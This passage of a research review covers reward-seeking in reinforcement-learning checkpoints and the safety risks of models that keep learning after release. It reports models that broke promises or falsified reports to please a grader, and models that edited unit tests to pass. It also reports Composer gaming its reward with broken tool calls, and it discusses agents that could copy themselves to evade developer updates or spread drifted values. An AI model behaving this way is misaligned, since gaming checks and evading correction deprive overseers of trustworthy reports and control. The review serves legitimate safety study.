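The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please different parties: the grader, the leadership and users. It identified the right party for the first two models. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started with a preference for the grader.

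### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then compared four checkpoints saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on two of the other three main sets.

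Another version of the experiment tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can finish only by breaking that promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
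|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Latest | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the latest checkpoint's rate before training on any invented documents. The large effect therefore came from teaching the model that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped it from breaking promises. This is a disturbing way for a model to become honest, since the honesty could disappear once the model believes that the grader rewards something else. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

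Counting how often the models mentioned their grader would have missed most of this change. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the earliest and latest checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

The experiment compares more reinforcement learning with less, but doesn't compare varied training with narrow training. Its results therefore fit the idea that reward-seeking spreads during training, but can't show that variety causes the spread. The evidence also comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks.

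Another result suggests that a grader that rewards cheating can encourage reward-seeking even without much variety in the training tasks. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them, even though their extra training covered only one kind of task.

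### No such effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026 a participant in an AI safety course tried to reproduce the finding on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect didn't appear. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, meaning that a program could check the answers. Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of training to encourage reward-seeking.

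The difference has several possible explanations. The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, whereas Olmo 3's developers trained it on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse answers before reinforcement learning began. If the starting point matters as much as it does in the toy models, that earlier training could have favoured other motives. Olmo 3 also has at most 32 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning may have been too short for reward-seeking to spread. It may also have had fewer faulty graders to exploit.

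The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor. The replication trained small add-on modules called adapters, while Højmark and colleagues retrained all the parameters of the o3 checkpoints. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because adapters were enough for gpt-oss-120b. Training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader would test whether the same documents and tasks can detect a model that does so.

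For now, the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning with checkable answers always produces measurable reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about whether longer or more varied training would. A direct test of variety would be to train copies of one model for the same number of steps on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, with the same share of faulty graders in each set, and then compare the copies' contrastive gaps.

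### Does alignment training carry over?

If varied training helps general dispositions to spread, developers could use it to spread good ones. To test this, OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). Scores improved on dozens of measures of good behaviour, including in domains that the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

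Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They used their own scenarios because OpenAI hadn't published the details of its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for only 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per update, or 51,200 attempts in all. The model improved in held-out domains and on general alignment tests, and became more robust to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models and that the newer models had less room to improve.

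The content of the training can matter more than its resemblance to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice differs from being in the dilemma. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In the terms of the three-outcome proposal, the advice and stories may have strengthened a disposition that many situations share, while the direct training may have taught a response to one recognisable kind of situation.

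Anthropic's experience since then has been less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of its interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the successful experiments, which show only that some training can carry over. But it means that good results on several benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations unlike any of them.

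A model can also score well for the wrong reason. A reward-seeking model would learn from alignment training what graders reward in such scenarios and score well wherever it expected the same kind of grader. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. The contrastive method could help identify why a model scores well. If a model trained for honesty stays honest after learning that its grader rewards something else, its honesty probably doesn't depend on the grader. If it starts breaking promises, the training has mainly changed what it expects graders to reward.

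## What changes when a model keeps learning after release

Developers test one fixed copy of a model for traits such as honesty, and they usually release that same copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its parameters, evaluates it and deploys it. Conversations with users don't change the parameters. The developer may later use those conversations to train a new version, which then goes through the same steps.

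Freezing a model after testing guarantees that people use the same model that the testers examined. If it refused requests to write malware in the tests, it will keep refusing those same requests, apart from random variation, until the developer replaces it. The tests don't guarantee how it will respond to requests unlike those tested, and a frozen model becomes outdated as the world changes.

### Memories, new versions and live updates

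The essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) defines a continual learner as an agent that receives persistent updates while in use. An update can change the model's weights, its stored memories, the tools available to it, or the program that connects the model to those memories and tools.

Stored text is already widely used. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that reads a user's past chats with ChatGPT and rewrites a set of notes that the model can use in later chats. If a user mentions a July trip to Singapore, the process later updates the note to record that the trip is over. Without that correction, the outdated note might lead ChatGPT to recommend Singapore restaurants to someone who is back in California.

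Anthropic offers a similar system for agents, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that memories are stored as files, which developers can export and manage. In May 2026 the company added its own "dreaming" process as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the process looks for recurring mistakes in past sessions and combines lessons from several agents. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

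In both systems the weights stay fixed, so the model learns only through its context. Periodic retraining changes the weights, but each round produces a new frozen version that the developer can test. This was still normal practice in September 2026. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart that month, and that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

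Cursor, which makes programming software, has shortened the cycle to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts the reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly. In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

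Composer is a specialised model, and its weights are still fixed for a few hours at a time. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

### An experiment with three simulated users

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters while it worked for three users simulated by a larger language model. A student used it to do mathematics homework, a teaching assistant used it to grade the homework, and a teacher used it to write comments. Each user had preferences that the opening message didn't mention. The student wanted to hide the use of AI and objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments.

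The system learned from each user's reply in two ways. A judging model rated the reply as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and this rating served as the reward. If the reply contained a useful correction, the judging model also turned it into a hint. The training program compared the working model's token probabilities with and without the hint, and adjusted the weights so the model would answer more as if it had seen the hint. It updated the weights after every 16 samples.

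The researchers counted the sessions needed before the model's first answer met the user's preference three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials.

| Method | Sessions, one system for all three users | Sessions, a separate system for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
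| Text memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Weight updates were clearly faster than text memory only when the three users shared a model. For the student alone, the model took 13.4 sessions to adapt with text memory and 19.2 with weight updates. The experiment shows that a small model can adapt to simple preferences within a few sessions. It measured how fast the model adapted, not whether helping the student hide the use of AI made it less honest in other tasks.

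### Would a wrong goal correct itself?

Continual learning could correct goal misgeneralization in some cases. A delivery robot that takes parcels to the storeroom instead of the post room will keep doing so if its weights are frozen. If it keeps learning, it would receive no reward at the storeroom and could eventually learn to find the post room.

However, a model that keeps learning can correct a mistake only after making it. *Goal Misgeneralization* treats everything an agent has experienced so far as its training data, so each new action tests what the agent learned before. If that experience fits more than one goal, an agent that is still learning can pursue the wrong goal, just like one that has stopped learning.

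Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that chops trees. It lives in a grid of 10 by 10 cells that starts with 10 trees, and receives a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. It never stops learning, and nobody resets its environment. If n trees remain and n is below 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
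|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 million steps |

The best strategy is to chop less when trees are scarce. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement brought more reward, so it couldn't learn from experience whether to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment it was learning in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. When trees returned, it learned to spare the last few, and eventually kept six to nine standing in most copies.

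The agent recovered only because the chance of a new tree never fell to zero. When Shah and colleagues set that minimum chance to zero, the agent again destroyed all the trees and never recovered. It could still learn, but its environment no longer contained any reward to learn from.

Correcting a model after a mistake helps less if the mistake can't be undone. A coding assistant that calls an outdated function gets an error message and can learn from it. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database may learn never to do it again, but the data are still lost. An agent could also prevent later correction, for example by running a copy of itself on a server where its developers can't update it. Large-scale use adds to the problem because many copies can make the same mistake before the next update. If a mistake occurs once in 100,000 requests and the model handles 10 million requests between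 updates, it will happen about 100 times before training can correct it.

Correction also requires feedback that penalises the error. Cursor's training program originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers found both problems and corrected the training, but until then, continued learning had made Composer's behaviour worse.

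### How goals could shift in use

A model that starts with the right goal could also lose it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series by Subramani and colleagues, describes three ways this could happen.

Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add tasks that reinforce good behaviour. If the model keeps learning after release, its tasks come from users and nobody selects them. The essay compares this with human work, where people paid for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. It cites the homework experiment as an example of poor incentives, because the student rewards answers that conceal the use of AI.

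This part of the argument has the most experimental support. Composer learned to exploit its reward during real use, and in Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan's talk on models that change after release, cites a finding that fine-tuning on even harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a language model's safety behaviour. None of these results shows that everyday use gives a model a lasting new goal, but they make it plausible that unselected data could do so.

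Reflection could also change a model's values. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might begin with common-sense morality and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Subramani and colleagues expect a capable agent to reflect on its goals when they conflict, when human preferences are unclear, or when its understanding of a concept such as consciousness changes. A model without memory loses its conclusions when the chat ends, but a continual learner could store them and act on them later.

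The new values could be an improvement, or they could be disastrous, because an extreme concern with preventing suffering could seem to justify killing. This argument has no experimental support yet. Subramani and colleagues list experiments on goal shifts and changes in concepts as future work, and report that several other researchers disagree about what would trigger value systematization.

The third possibility is that values spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that values which motivate a model to influence future copies are especially likely to spread. This resembles natural selection, because a value gets copied more often if it leads an agent to write it into shared memory. This spread could also reinforce the other two processes, if an agent picked up a bad tendency from its work, developed it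 through reflection and then passed it on.

Some observational evidence supports an indirect version. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuade users to start them in new chats and to post prompts that help others do the same. Anthropic's system for combining lessons from several agents is a direct channel, but it is meant for useful lessons, and nobody has shown harmful values spreading through it.

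### Why test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how learning after release causes problems for testing. CodeBot's weights change as people use it. Before release, it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Security researchers then discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes more capable. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns to give way when they object, even to the few who intend harm. After six months, the original test results are no longer accurate, even though nobody attacked the model.

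Repeating the tests is expensive. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Automatic tests might keep up with a new version every five hours, but expert testing that takes weeks could not. Chan points out that the reinforcement learning developers use to align models before release is also too expensive to repeat constantly.

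Frequent testing could even become misleading. If the results feed back into training, the model can overfit to the tests and learn a conditional policy of behaving well only when a request looks like a test.

Text memories leave the weights unchanged, but they still make tests less informative. Testers usually give the model an empty or artificial memory, while a user's memory may hold months of history. Subramani and colleagues think developers could generate an artificial memory of the same size, but would find it much harder to reproduce how events build on one another over months of use. The model therefore receives different inputs in testing than in use, which is a distribution shift.

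Learning after release can also undo precautions taken with the training data. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material before pretraining, but a model that keeps learning could encounter it later. A malicious user could supply it one example at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

### Regulating a model that changes

Some laws are written as if a model stops changing once it is released. Wilf-Townsend, writing in Lawfare, points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of their capabilities. If a model can gain capabilities in use, the computing power used in its original training becomes a less reliable guide to whether it needs regulation. An audit before release can also become outdated. It could find that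 a model gives little help with biological weapons, but the model might then learn more while working in a pharmaceutical laboratory.

Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is liable for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, another company retrains the model for insurance work, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent who caused the change may have no way to detect it, and the developer, despite its expertise, no longer controls how the model changes. Regulators could limit the kinds of learning that developers allow, or they could monitor each user's copy of the model, though that could threaten users' privacy.

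### Benefits and safeguards

Developers have to weigh these risks against the drawbacks of keeping a model frozen. A frozen CodeBot would have no information about software released after its training, and would repeat a mistake however often a user corrected it. When developers discover a fault, they can also send a correction quickly to a system that already updates every few hours. Real users can expose faults that a simulation misses. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. That check is weaker when the user wants something harmful, as the student did.

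One proposed safeguard is to require a new evaluation once a model has changed by more than a set amount from the version that testers examined. Limiting each update separately would not be enough, because small changes accumulate. If every update raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.1% of its current value, the rate would be almost six times as high after a year of updates every five hours. The choice of requests used to measure the change also matters, because stability on everyday requests may be poor evidence of stability on rare, dangerous ones, as with the dissimilar tasks in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

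Memories stored as readable text are easier to control than weights. A developer can search them for signs of a changed goal and delete a harmful entry, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, from The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's dreaming process leaves the original memory intact when it builds a new one, so a bad update should be easy to reverse.

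Storing memory as readable text has limits, however. Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may not include every detail the system can use. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent could spread its memories without access to its weights. And if text memory proves inadequate for difficult work such as research, developers will have a reason to allow changes to the weights.

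For repeated testing, Chan suggests methods that need little enough compute to run while the model is in use, such as small classifiers that monitor its internal activity. Another option is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a relation between answers still holds even though the correct answers may have changed. For instance, traffic laws may differ between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way day and night. Chan cautions that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are unlikely to be sufficient.

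Developers could also keep training the model's character after release. Subramani and colleagues suggest adding a little of this training to a cycle like Cursor's, perhaps every day, before the updated model goes back into use. This is plausible because replay has worked against forgetting, but alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, so the model might keep its good behaviour only in situations like those in the daily training.

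Researchers could test this by extending the homework experiment. They could train two copies of a model for hundreds of sessions with the student, give only one copy regular character training, and then compare the copies' honesty in tasks unrelated to homework.
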